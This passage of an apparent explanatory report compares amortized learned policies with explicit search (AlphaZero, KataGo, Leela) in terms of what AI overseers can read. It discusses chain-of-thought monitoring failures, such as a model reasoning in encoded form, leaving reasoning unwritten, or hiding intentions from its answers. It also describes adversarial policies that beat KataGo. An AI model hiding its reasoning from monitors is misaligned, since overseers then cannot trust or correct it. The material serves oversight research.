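# Overseeing AI decisions: fast learned policies compared with explicit search and written reasoning

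## Two ways of reaching a decision and what an overseer can see

An AI system can choose an action, such as a chess move, a delivery route or the next command to run on a server, in two broad ways. In explicit search, it considers alternatives when the decision comes up, scores them and takes the best. With an amortized policy, it applies a function learned in training that maps situations of this sort directly to actions. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the work of finding good actions is done once, in training, and reused in every later decision.

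A van driver with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. A search program generates orders, adds up the distance for each and keeps the shortest it finds. If a flood has shut a bridge and the map shows it, the program routes around the bridge. A trained planner has instead learned from thousands of past days and good routes for them, and it produces a route in one step. On an ordinary day the two routes may be identical. On the day of the flood, the trained planner may still produce a good route, but that depends on how its training carries over to an unfamiliar map. The search program can also list the routes it rejected, with their lengths, whereas the trained planner outputs only a route.

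That last difference matters most to people who supervise AI systems, because they want to know what a system is about to do and why. The two processes give them different things to read.

### The two processes in symbols

Write s for the situation, a for an action, and J(a; s) for the score of that action in that situation. Explicit search solves

`a*(s) = argmax_a J(a; s)`

afresh for each s, where argmax_a means "the a that makes the following quantity largest". Real programs can seldom examine every a, so they settle for the best one they come across.

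An amortized policy is a function f_φ with adjustable numbers φ. Training sets those numbers once:

`φ* = argmin_φ E_s[ loss(f_φ(s), a*(s)) ]`

Here E_s is an average over the situations in training, and the loss measures how far the function's output is from the good action. After training, φ stays fixed at φ* and the system chooses its action by computing a = f_φ(s). In current systems f_φ is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

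That last step does not use the score J. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) makes this part of the definition of a fully amortized model, which maps a situation to a solution without accessing the objective. A semi-amortized model still uses the objective, typically over several rounds. The average E_s covers only the situations supplied in training, so the formula does not constrain f_φ in any others.

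Training in this form needs solved examples, which are often unavailable. Amos describes an alternative that scores the function's own outputs, which in the notation above is `φ* = argmax_φ E_s[ J(f_φ(s); s) ]`. Reinforcement learning is similar in that a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earned reward. The objective shapes the network throughout training but is still not used when the network acts.

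### From statistics to AI safety

The word "amortized" reached machine learning through variational inference, a branch of statistics. A researcher there has a model of how hidden causes z produce data x, for instance how an intended digit and a style of handwriting produce an image, and wants to know which causes lie behind a given image. The exact answer usually costs too much to compute. So the researcher picks a simple family of probability distributions, often bell curves, and looks for the member q that fits best. One way is to fit a separate q to every image. The other is to train a network, called an encoder, that takes in any image and puts out the parameters of its bell curve. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) gives the two as a pair of equations, here in slightly simpler notation:

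`q*_x = argmax_q E_{z~q}[ ln p(x,z) − ln q(z) ]`, for each x

`f* = argmax_f E_x[ E_{z~f(x)}[ ln p(x,z) − ln f(x)(z) ] ]`

Both lines maximize the same quantity, which rises when q favors causes that would make the data probable and falls when q is narrower than the evidence warrants. They differ only in which parameters they adjust. According to *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025), fitting n images separately means optimizing n sets of parameters, while the encoder has a single set that also works for new images.

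Amos reports that an encoder for handwritten digits handled a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds, about 20,000 times as long.

The encoder's prediction is less accurate than a fit made specially for that data point, and statisticians call the difference the amortization gap. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gap made up about half of the total shortfall from the exact answer, and the simplicity of the chosen family accounted for the rest. On CIFAR, a harder set of color photographs, the amortization gap was by far the larger part. A bigger encoder narrowed the gap. Fitting each case separately took so much computation that the experimenters could check only 1,000 of the digits and 100 of the photographs. For this reason, researchers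 began combining the two approaches early on. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes a method in which the encoder makes a first guess and an iterative procedure then improves it for the case at hand.

Beren Millidge brought the distinction into AI safety with *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the company Conjecture. "Direct" optimization in the post is what this report calls explicit search. Millidge argued that safety researchers had mostly pictured future AI as a planner that computes the best action on the spot, while almost all contemporary machine learning is amortized. On this view, a system trained by reinforcement learning repeats and generalizes behavior that led to reward before, rather than pursuing reward when it acts. Millidge also argued that amortized systems are likely to be safer, which readers disputed.

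Readers also checked the mathematics. One noticed that the formula maximized a loss, which should be minimized, and the forum version of the post now has the right sign. Another objected that the formula for direct optimization compares a distribution over parameters with a joint distribution over parameters and data, when it should use the posterior (the distribution over parameters given the data). This slip is harmless because, for a fixed data point, the two versions differ only by a term that does not depend on the fitted distribution, so the best fit is the same. The same reader made a stronger objection, that Millidge describes direct optimization as choosing a response to a situation but writes it as fitting the parameters of a distribution. The amortized formula also confuses the symbols for a network's weights and its outputs. The reader proposed writing direct optimization as a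 plain argmin over actions and amortized optimization as a trained function. Apart from notation, these are the formulas in the previous section.

Millidge held that with unlimited computing power a direct optimizer finds the best action, whereas an amortized one can only converge on the best prediction its dataset supports. A commenter questioned how sharp this distinction is, pointing out that computing power can also produce more data, so a system that practices without limit does not have a fixed dataset.

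### Why real systems combine the two

Search needs a way to propose alternatives and a way to judge them, and trained networks are good at both. Millidge gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which uses learned predictions to start its search in promising places and to cut it short. Search can also supply training data for networks. One commenter on Millidge's post described a developer who has a reward model, a network that scores answers. The developer can have a language model write many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is a small explicit search. Or the developer can train the language model against the same scores until a single answer tends to be good. A method between these two is to collect the highest-scoring answers from the search and train the language model on them.

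That last step is a form of distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger process. Developers also apply it to reasoning. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that distilled long written reasoning into models that answer directly.

Language models are hard to place on this scale. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each forward pass produces probabilities for the next token, and the surrounding program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Each token therefore comes from an amortized policy, but over many tokens the model can do things that no single pass could. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains why this is so for the transformer, the standard design for language models. A single pass allows only a limited amount of step-by-step processing, and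 a result from a late layer can return to the early layers only through a token the model writes.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer or action. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. Millidge describes chain of thought as a very basic form of planning, which seems right but incomplete. A chain of thought may list three options and compare them, but the design doesn't require this, and the program contains no J that the comparison has to use.

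Users can now choose roughly where on the scale they want to be. Sebastian Raschka observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 release offered three model sizes, which roughly reflect how much computation went into training, and separate effort settings, which control how much goes into each answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls a short correct answer from a well-trained model "amortized inference" and extra computation when the question is asked "un-amortized", though it acknowledges in a footnote that "amortized inference" has a narrower meaning in statistics.

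Some fast models, such as Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, write no text. They take in a situation and a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option from one forward pass. Chen and colleagues tested models of this kind. On 78,362 questions that call for a judgment on a given input, Jev got 72.6% right, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Luna, a fast general language model with its reasoning switched off, at 71.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, which cannot switch its reasoning off, reached 81.1% at about 70 times the cost of a fast model. In tasks that require a long run of actions, four small single-pass models succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, against 32.9% for Gemma-4-31B. Gemma-4-31B also answers from one forward pass without reasoning in the benchmark's main set-up, so this last gap must come from what training put into the network rather than from deliberation.

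Many writers describe this distinction using Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, classes language models as System 2 machines because they generate text token by token. The analogy correctly suggests that fast systems use less time and computation, while slow ones can handle longer problems. It misleads when it suggests that fast decisions are careless or that slow ones are open to inspection. Psychologists find that people's analytical answers are often the first ones that come to mind (*Single-Heuristic Reasoning*), and a machine can take many steps without recording any of them in words.

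### What an overseer can read

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is the person or model that reads this evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use another language model as the monitor. The evidence comes in three kinds.

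Actions are the moves a system plays, the messages it sends and the commands it runs. An overseer can always read them, since an action that affects the world leaves some trace, but they can be weak evidence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors detected much less from actions alone than from the reasoning. In several examples, the prompt contained a cue relevant to the answer. The model's reasoning explicitly made the connection to the cue, but its final answer omitted it, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation.

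A recorded intermediate process is anything readable that the system produces between observing a situation and acting on it, such as the van program's list of rejected routes, a chess program's tree of variations, or a chain of thought. Explicit search can produce such a record as a by-product, but a fully amortized policy doesn't produce one.

Every system that contains a network has activations, and a developer with access to the network can save all of them. They are numbers without labels, so a researcher needs a tool to interpret them, such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read one chosen fact from activations.

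How much a record is worth depends on what the monitor could have worked out without it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) turns this into a subtraction. Take the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the chain of thought, and the best possible monitor that sees the prompt alone; the uplift is

`δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt`

where each α is a monitor's accuracy at detecting some property of the behavior. If a request is so suspicious that a monitor could guess the outcome from the request, δ is close to zero however candid the reasoning is.

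### Four questions to ask of a record

The records an overseer can inspect differ in how complete they are. A search log can contain every alternative the program considered, but if a network scored those alternatives, the log contains the scores and not the reasons for them. Saved activations omit nothing. A chain of thought is not guaranteed to be complete, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists two main ways monitoring can fail: the model may reason in an illegible or encoded form, or it may not write its reasoning down.

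An overseer also needs to know whether what they can see caused the decision. The van program picks its route by comparing the lengths in its list, so the list is the cause. With written reasoning, this has to be tested. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps contributed to a model's answer, then tested whether the steps that contributed could be identified from the text alone. They could be identified reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. A model's activations together produce its output, but a fact that a probe finds in them may play no part in it. Researchers test for that by activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another to see whether the output changes.

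Oversight depends partly on whether a person can read the record in time, because a monitor meant to block a harmful action has to finish before the action does its damage. Jev returned its decisions in about a third of a second. Slower systems give the reader more time but also more to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats length, repetition and backtracking as obstacles to a reader, and all three are common when a model is working something out. Each line of a search log is clear, but nobody can read a log of several million positions without another program to summarize it.

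The methods differ in whether an overseer can see the objective. In the van program, the objective J is a line of code that specifies the shortest distance, and an overseer who thinks it should specify the shortest time can change it. By Amos's definition, a fully amortized policy has no such line, so an overseer has to use the policy's behavior or activations to infer what training instilled. A chain of thought may state an aim outright, even a bad one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect this sometimes: training that rewards only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, so an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers can still appear in the reasoning.

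## Tree search, the record it leaves, and its compression into a network

Researchers have combined explicit search with fast learned policies most thoroughly in board games. The best-known result is AlphaZero, a single method for learning chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It starts from the rules alone and improves by playing against itself. AlphaZero generalizes an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's search in enough detail to follow a single decision from start to finish.

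Both programs pair a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a number estimating the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A network that outputs move probabilities is called a policy network, and one that estimates outcomes is called a value network. AlphaZero uses a single network for both. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses the network's estimate instead.

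### One simulation

The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. Each branch stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability the policy network gave to move a in position s. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken that branch, and Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions it reached through it.

The search grows the tree through simulations. A simulation starts at the root and follows the move with the highest score, where the score is

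`Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))`

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves from s, and c is a constant that the developers choose. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The second favors moves that the network rated highly, but it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The program then applies the rule at the next position, from the opponent's side, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

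The program then runs the network once on that new position and adds it to the tree. Each legal move from there gets a branch with no visits, a value of zero and a prior from the network. The program then carries the network's value estimate back along the path to the root. At each branch, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average value, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

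After the last simulation, the search returns a probability for each move at the root, proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ), where N(s,a) is the move's visit count. When the temperature τ is 1, each probability is the move's share of the visits. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most visited move, and in the limit as τ approaches 0, the program always plays that move.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in its training games, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional engine of the time, examined 70 million. AlphaZero could examine so few because its network directed the search toward promising moves. Its search record is therefore much shorter, but the network also determines which positions are missing from it.

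### A worked position

Suppose a program has three legal moves (A, B and C), c is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations. The square root of ΣN is then 10.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Value Q | Score for the next simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.70 × 10/25 = 0.38 |
| B | 0.25 | 75 | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.25 × 10/76 ≈ 0.48 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.30 |

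The next simulation will go to B. If the program had to move now, it would play B, although the network alone rated A much higher.

The search could have arrived at these numbers as follows. The first nine simulations go through A because of its high prior, and the network values the positions there at 0.50 on average. Before the tenth simulation, A's score is 0.50 + 0.70 × 3/10 = 0.71. B has no visits, so its score is 0.25 × 3/1 = 0.75, and the search tries B for the first time. The result is poor, so the search returns to A, where it finds a strong reply by the opponent. A's next fifteen visits average −0.14, which lowers its overall value to 0.10. B's first three visits average slightly less than zero, but later ones find a good continuation and raise its value to 0.45.

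An overseer with the saved tree can recover most of this history. Under A, the opponent's most visited reply is the refutation, and a competent player can set up the board and check it. The most visited moves below B give the program's predicted line of play. The overseer can also see which options the program rejected and how much it searched each one. The visit counts actually cause the decision, because the program plays the move with the largest count, which here is B with 75.

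The summary at the root can still mislead. A's value of 0.10 looks like a roughly even game, but it mixes nine visits from before the refutation with fifteen from after it. The value under the opponent's best reply, about −0.14, is a better measure of how bad A is.

The tree records the value network's scores for the positions at the ends of the branches, but not what led the network to those scores. An expert at the game can often see why such a position is bad, but on a problem people understand less well than chess, the overseer would have to take the score on trust.

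The tree also contains almost nothing about C. Its value of 0.05 comes from one run of the network, and the search has explored none of the opponent's replies. C might be a mistake or a brilliant sacrifice. The search visited C only once because its prior is low, and the tree doesn't record why the network assigned that prior. If all the values stayed the same, C would not get a second visit until about the 280th simulation. In training games, developers counter this by mixing random noise into the root priors, with a weight of one quarter in AlphaGo Zero, so that any move may be tried.

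### Systems that explain search trees

A real search tree has thousands of branches, and most users can't interpret visit counts. Baier and Kaisers named the effort to explain search programs "explainable search" in a 2020 workshop paper, and in 2021 they set out what an explainable Monte Carlo tree search would need. The field is still small. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) lists only a handful of approaches, most of them for single-player games whose rules and strategy the designers already knew.

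One approach, used by a system called LogiEx, is to translate a user's question into formal logic and check it against the tree. A language model first sorts the question into a type. LogiEx then fills in a logical template for that type and evaluates it against the recorded search, and the language model writes up the answer. An expert must write the templates and variables, and even a small change to the task can require rewriting them.

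Kowalski and colleagues built a program to generate explanations for games that nobody has studied. It works with Ludii, a collection of more than 1,400 games, and uses common additions to tree search that gather extra statistics. One addition tracks which positions are proven wins or losses. This let the program explain a move in Breakthrough, a game in which players race pieces across the board, by stating that the move led to a proven win in two turns. A proven win is a much firmer explanation than an average of network scores. The paper presents six positions with their explanations but reports no test with users.

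One of the six shows how an explanation can mislead while quoting the tree correctly. In a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program's explanation gave its chosen move an estimated win probability of 54.91% and put 95 other moves higher, the best of them at 100%. The reason given for passing over these moves was a second statistic, which scores a move by how well it did at any point in a simulation. There were 221 legal moves, and 1,111 of the 4,671 simulations went to the chosen one. Many of the 95 moves probably had only a few visits each, as C did, so their percentages meant very little. The explanation gave no visit counts that would have made this clear.

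*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logical templates with a language model, Llama 3.3. The model works out which position and move a question is about and writes an answer from the saved statistics. A separate step, which still relies on hand-written rules and a person, decides whether the tree holds enough evidence. If it doesn't, the system runs more simulations from the relevant position. For a user who asked about C, these simulations would show whether C is any good, but they couldn't explain the program's original choice because they played no part in it.

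The team tested their system on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The model identified the right position in 20 cases and the right action in 15. The check for sufficient evidence was correct all 21 times. The researchers then looked for key facts in each finished explanation, such as the agent's action and the risks, and 15 of the 21 explanations contained all of them. They note that this test measures whether an explanation mentions the evidence, and they have not yet run a study with users.

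In the paper's sample answer, the system was asked why the agent moved left. It replied that it had rejected moving down and right because of their high risks of 34.1% and 60.0%. A few lines later, it put the risk of moving down at 78.4% and the risk of the chosen move at 58.4%, only slightly lower than that of moving right. It did not mention moving up. An overseer needs the search tree to check such a summary.

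### Errors that the search takes over from its network

All of this assumes that the values in the tree are roughly right. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, note that search improves on the network's own choice only when its value estimates are accurate enough. Averaging many estimates removes errors that differ from one position to the next, but not an error the network makes in every position of a certain kind. If the positions searched under B are of that kind, all 75 visits to B would repeat the same error.

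KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, makes such a mistake. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy and could run its network on any position, but couldn't see the network's weights. The first version won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early. After the team fixed that weakness, they trained a second opponent, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

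This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacker is not a strong Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

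For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often reversed this estimate only one move before the capture. An overseer reading the search log during the game would have found thousands of evaluations in agreement, all from the same network with the same blind spot. The log gave no warning, even though it was a complete record of the search that determined KataGo's moves.

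Searching further helped KataGo judge the decisive positions more accurately and lowered the attack's win rate, but how much search helps depends on the error. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes another attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective at higher visit counts. A new cyclic attack won 56% of games against a stronger network from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits. Search probably corrects the two-stone error more easily because its consequences follow within a few moves, so the tree reaches positions that the network scores correctly.

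Attempts to train the weakness away have had limited success. KataGo's developer started a small share of training games from cyclic positions, and the resulting networks defended well against the original attack. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against one of these networks at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, still beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, and cyclic attacks beat that too.

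Since the type of network does not explain the flaw, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. People do not share the flaw. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. This suggests that a useful check on a search needs both access to the log and a judge with different blind spots, such as a person or a separately trained network.

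### Training a network on the visits

AlphaZero's network learns from the program's own searches. Each position in a self-play game becomes a training example with two targets: the visit shares π from the search and the final result z of the game. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

`loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a ln p_a + k‖θ‖²`

where v is the network's value estimate and p_a its probability for move a. The last term, with a small constant k, discourages large weights. The middle term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives high probability to the moves that the search visited most.

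In the worked position, π is (0.24, 0.75, 0.01) and the network's current output is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The cross-entropy is

`−(0.24 ln 0.70 + 0.75 ln 0.25 + 0.01 ln 0.05) ≈ 1.16 nats`

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the network learned to output the visit shares exactly, the figure would fall to

`−(0.24 ln 0.24 + 0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.60 nats`

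It can't go lower, because 0.60 is the spread in the target itself.

This is distillation, in which the network learns to imitate the slower search. After training, the network can identify B as the best move in this position in one forward pass, while the search needed 100 simulations. The network learns from three shares and a game result, which don't include the reasons for choosing B, namely the opponent's refutation of A and the good continuation that raised B's value.

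The refutation may still enter the training data in another way. If the program samples its moves in proportion to visits, it will play A in about a quarter of games. It then searches the position after A, where the refuting reply should collect many visits. The network can learn that the reply is strong in that position, but no training example connects the reply to the choice of B over A. The network may do some look-ahead in its activations, but the training target doesn't require this, and an overseer would have no record of it.

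The visit shares also reflect how the search proceeded. Move A has 24% of the visits partly because the program had to run simulations to discover that A was bad. A network that copies the target and samples from it will therefore play this refuted move about one time in four.

### The loop of search and imitation

The method is powerful because training the network makes the next search better. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call the general scheme expert iteration and test it on the board game Hex. A network, the apprentice, learns to imitate the moves of a tree search, the expert, which then uses the network's quick judgments to search more effectively. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds strong moves from one position but learns nothing that carries over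 to others, while a network generalizes across positions.

The loop also changes what later records contain. Suppose the network learned its target exactly, so that C's prior fell from 0.05 to 0.01, and the program then searched the same position again. With B's value at 0.45, and without the random noise that developers add in training, C would not get its first visit until about the 2,200th simulation. A typical search would end before that, so the new tree would contain nothing about C except its prior. If C was the best move, each round would make the evidence for it harder to find. The noise is meant to prevent this, but whether it does so in a given search depends on chance.

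### Playing strength with and without search

In AlphaGo Zero, imitation did not transfer all of the search's strength to the network. Silver and colleagues tested the largest version with and without search, after 40 days and 29 million games of training. They measured strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached 5,185. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, it reached 3,055. The network alone was still a very strong player, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. Taken at face value, though, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

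In chess, the gap is smaller but still large. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Each program competed in three versions, one that ran 400 simulations per move and two without tree search, of which one used the policy network and the other the value network.

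| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The main purpose of that paper, first released as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", was to compress a different search program. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would take one processor thread about 8,864 days to compute. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the scores. Almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network could not have played well by memorizing.

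The network reached a tournament rating of 2,299, about 410 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. It solved 95.4% of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. The researchers conclude that a network can approximate Stockfish's search well, but that perfect distillation is not yet possible.

"Without search" needs some qualification, because the program does a very shallow explicit search. It runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest score. An overseer could save the scores and see which moves scored almost as high, but this record would not include any replies or continuations.

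The word "grandmaster" is also questionable. It rests on a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, while the network's rating against bots on the same site was 2,299. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" because online ratings are well above in-person ratings and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, on a separate scale for computer programs.

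Miłosz and colleagues also give two reasons why copying a search is a poor way to learn to play without one. First, visit counts only roughly indicate the best move for a player that cannot search afterward. Second, the training positions come from games between strong players that use search, while a network playing without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. They took a Leela network trained on visit counts and trained it further through self-play without search, rewarding it for results. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on forced mates in four moves. Its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly.

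In the puzzles it newly solved, the original network had ranked the right move second or third. The extra training recovered none of the puzzles in which the original network gave the right move a probability below about 5%. Once imitation has pushed the probability of a move like C low enough, a network practicing without search will seldom try it and so cannot learn that it works. A network trained only on puzzles improved the most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in actual play, so a compressed network should not be judged by only one kind of test.

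Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, found failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that its search hides. A developer who tests the complete program but ships only the network, because it is faster, has tested a different system from the one users get.

### How much of the search stays in the network

Comparing Elo ratings shows how much strength a program loses without search, but not what the network learned from any particular part of the search. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to isolate this in *When Search Teaches Style*. They wrote a small module that recognizes urgent tactical moves, such as blocking an opponent who is about to get five in a row. During training, the module changed the priors at the root of the search, but the network never saw the module's output directly. The network could learn from the module only through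 the visit counts and the games that followed.

The researchers trained some programs with the module and some without, then tested both kinds with the module on and off. Every test used 32 simulations per move. They measured how often a program made a defensive move that the position required.

With the module off, programs trained without it defended correctly in 13.8% of positions in Gomoku and 0.6% in Go, while programs trained with it reached 26.3% and 33.8%. The improvement must be in the networks, since the module was off for both groups. With the module on, every program scored between 99% and 100%, which the module's design guarantees in most positions. The networks had therefore learned a minor part of the behavior, and the rest still depended on the module.

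A milder version of the module, which raised the priors of urgent moves without ruling out the others, taught the networks about equally well. The networks stored what they learned differently in the two games. In Go, the total probability they gave to correct tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24%. In Gomoku, it rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, and the gain came mostly from small changes in how the networks ranked moves, which the 32 simulations then amplified. These were small networks trained on roughly 1,300 games each. The Go score of 0.6%, which looks like that of an untrained network, reflects a very weak player, and a stronger program might learn more.

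In a smaller test, on one training run in Gomoku, the team compared familiar and unfamiliar patterns with the module off. On new examples of patterns from training, the program that had learned with the module's strict version defended correctly in 47 of 271 positions, and the program trained without the module in none. On 1,500 positions with kinds of patterns that had not come up in training, the first program defended correctly in 67 and the second in 48. With the module switched on, both got 1,461 of those 1,500 right, because its rule worked on any board that fitted its definition. The network had mostly learned the patterns it had practiced.

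## What game-playing networks compute without a search program

A network trained to imitate a tree search may only recognize patterns on the current board, or its activations may also contain information about future moves. Researchers have examined the activations of several networks that play chess or the puzzle game Sokoban to find out which.

### Concepts in AlphaZero's activations

In early work, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to predict human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*). The probes were accurate for many concepts, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

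Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, then looked for concepts that people do not have. They used AlphaZero's search trees as a source of examples. In each tree they compared positions along the line the search preferred with positions along lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two:

`minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻`

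Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for positions in the preferred and rejected lines, and minimizing ‖v‖₁ keeps most entries of v at zero. The team kept a direction only if an earlier version of the network could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. That step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then compared the rest with human games and removed 27.1% of them as not new enough.

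Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and took a second test with new ones. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles, respectively. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. All four players studied the analysis, so there was no comparison group to show how much ordinary practice would have helped.

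Finding a concept in a network's activations does not by itself explain a move. The network may not use the concept, and a list of concepts does not show whether the network computes anything about later moves.

### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

The most detailed evidence on what game-playing networks compute without a search program comes from the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They ran it without its search program, so every decision came from one forward pass.

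This network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so each square has its own activations in every layer. The network's final score for a move depends only on the activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The researchers guessed that any representation of a future move would also be stored on that move's squares.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple pattern recognition might be enough to solve it. They also discarded the puzzles that the full network got wrong, because its activations might not contain the right line. That left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of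 the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice before any piece has moved.

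The team tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as a missing piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's, so that a shallow pattern was unlikely to explain the difference. They ran the original board through the network while replacing the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

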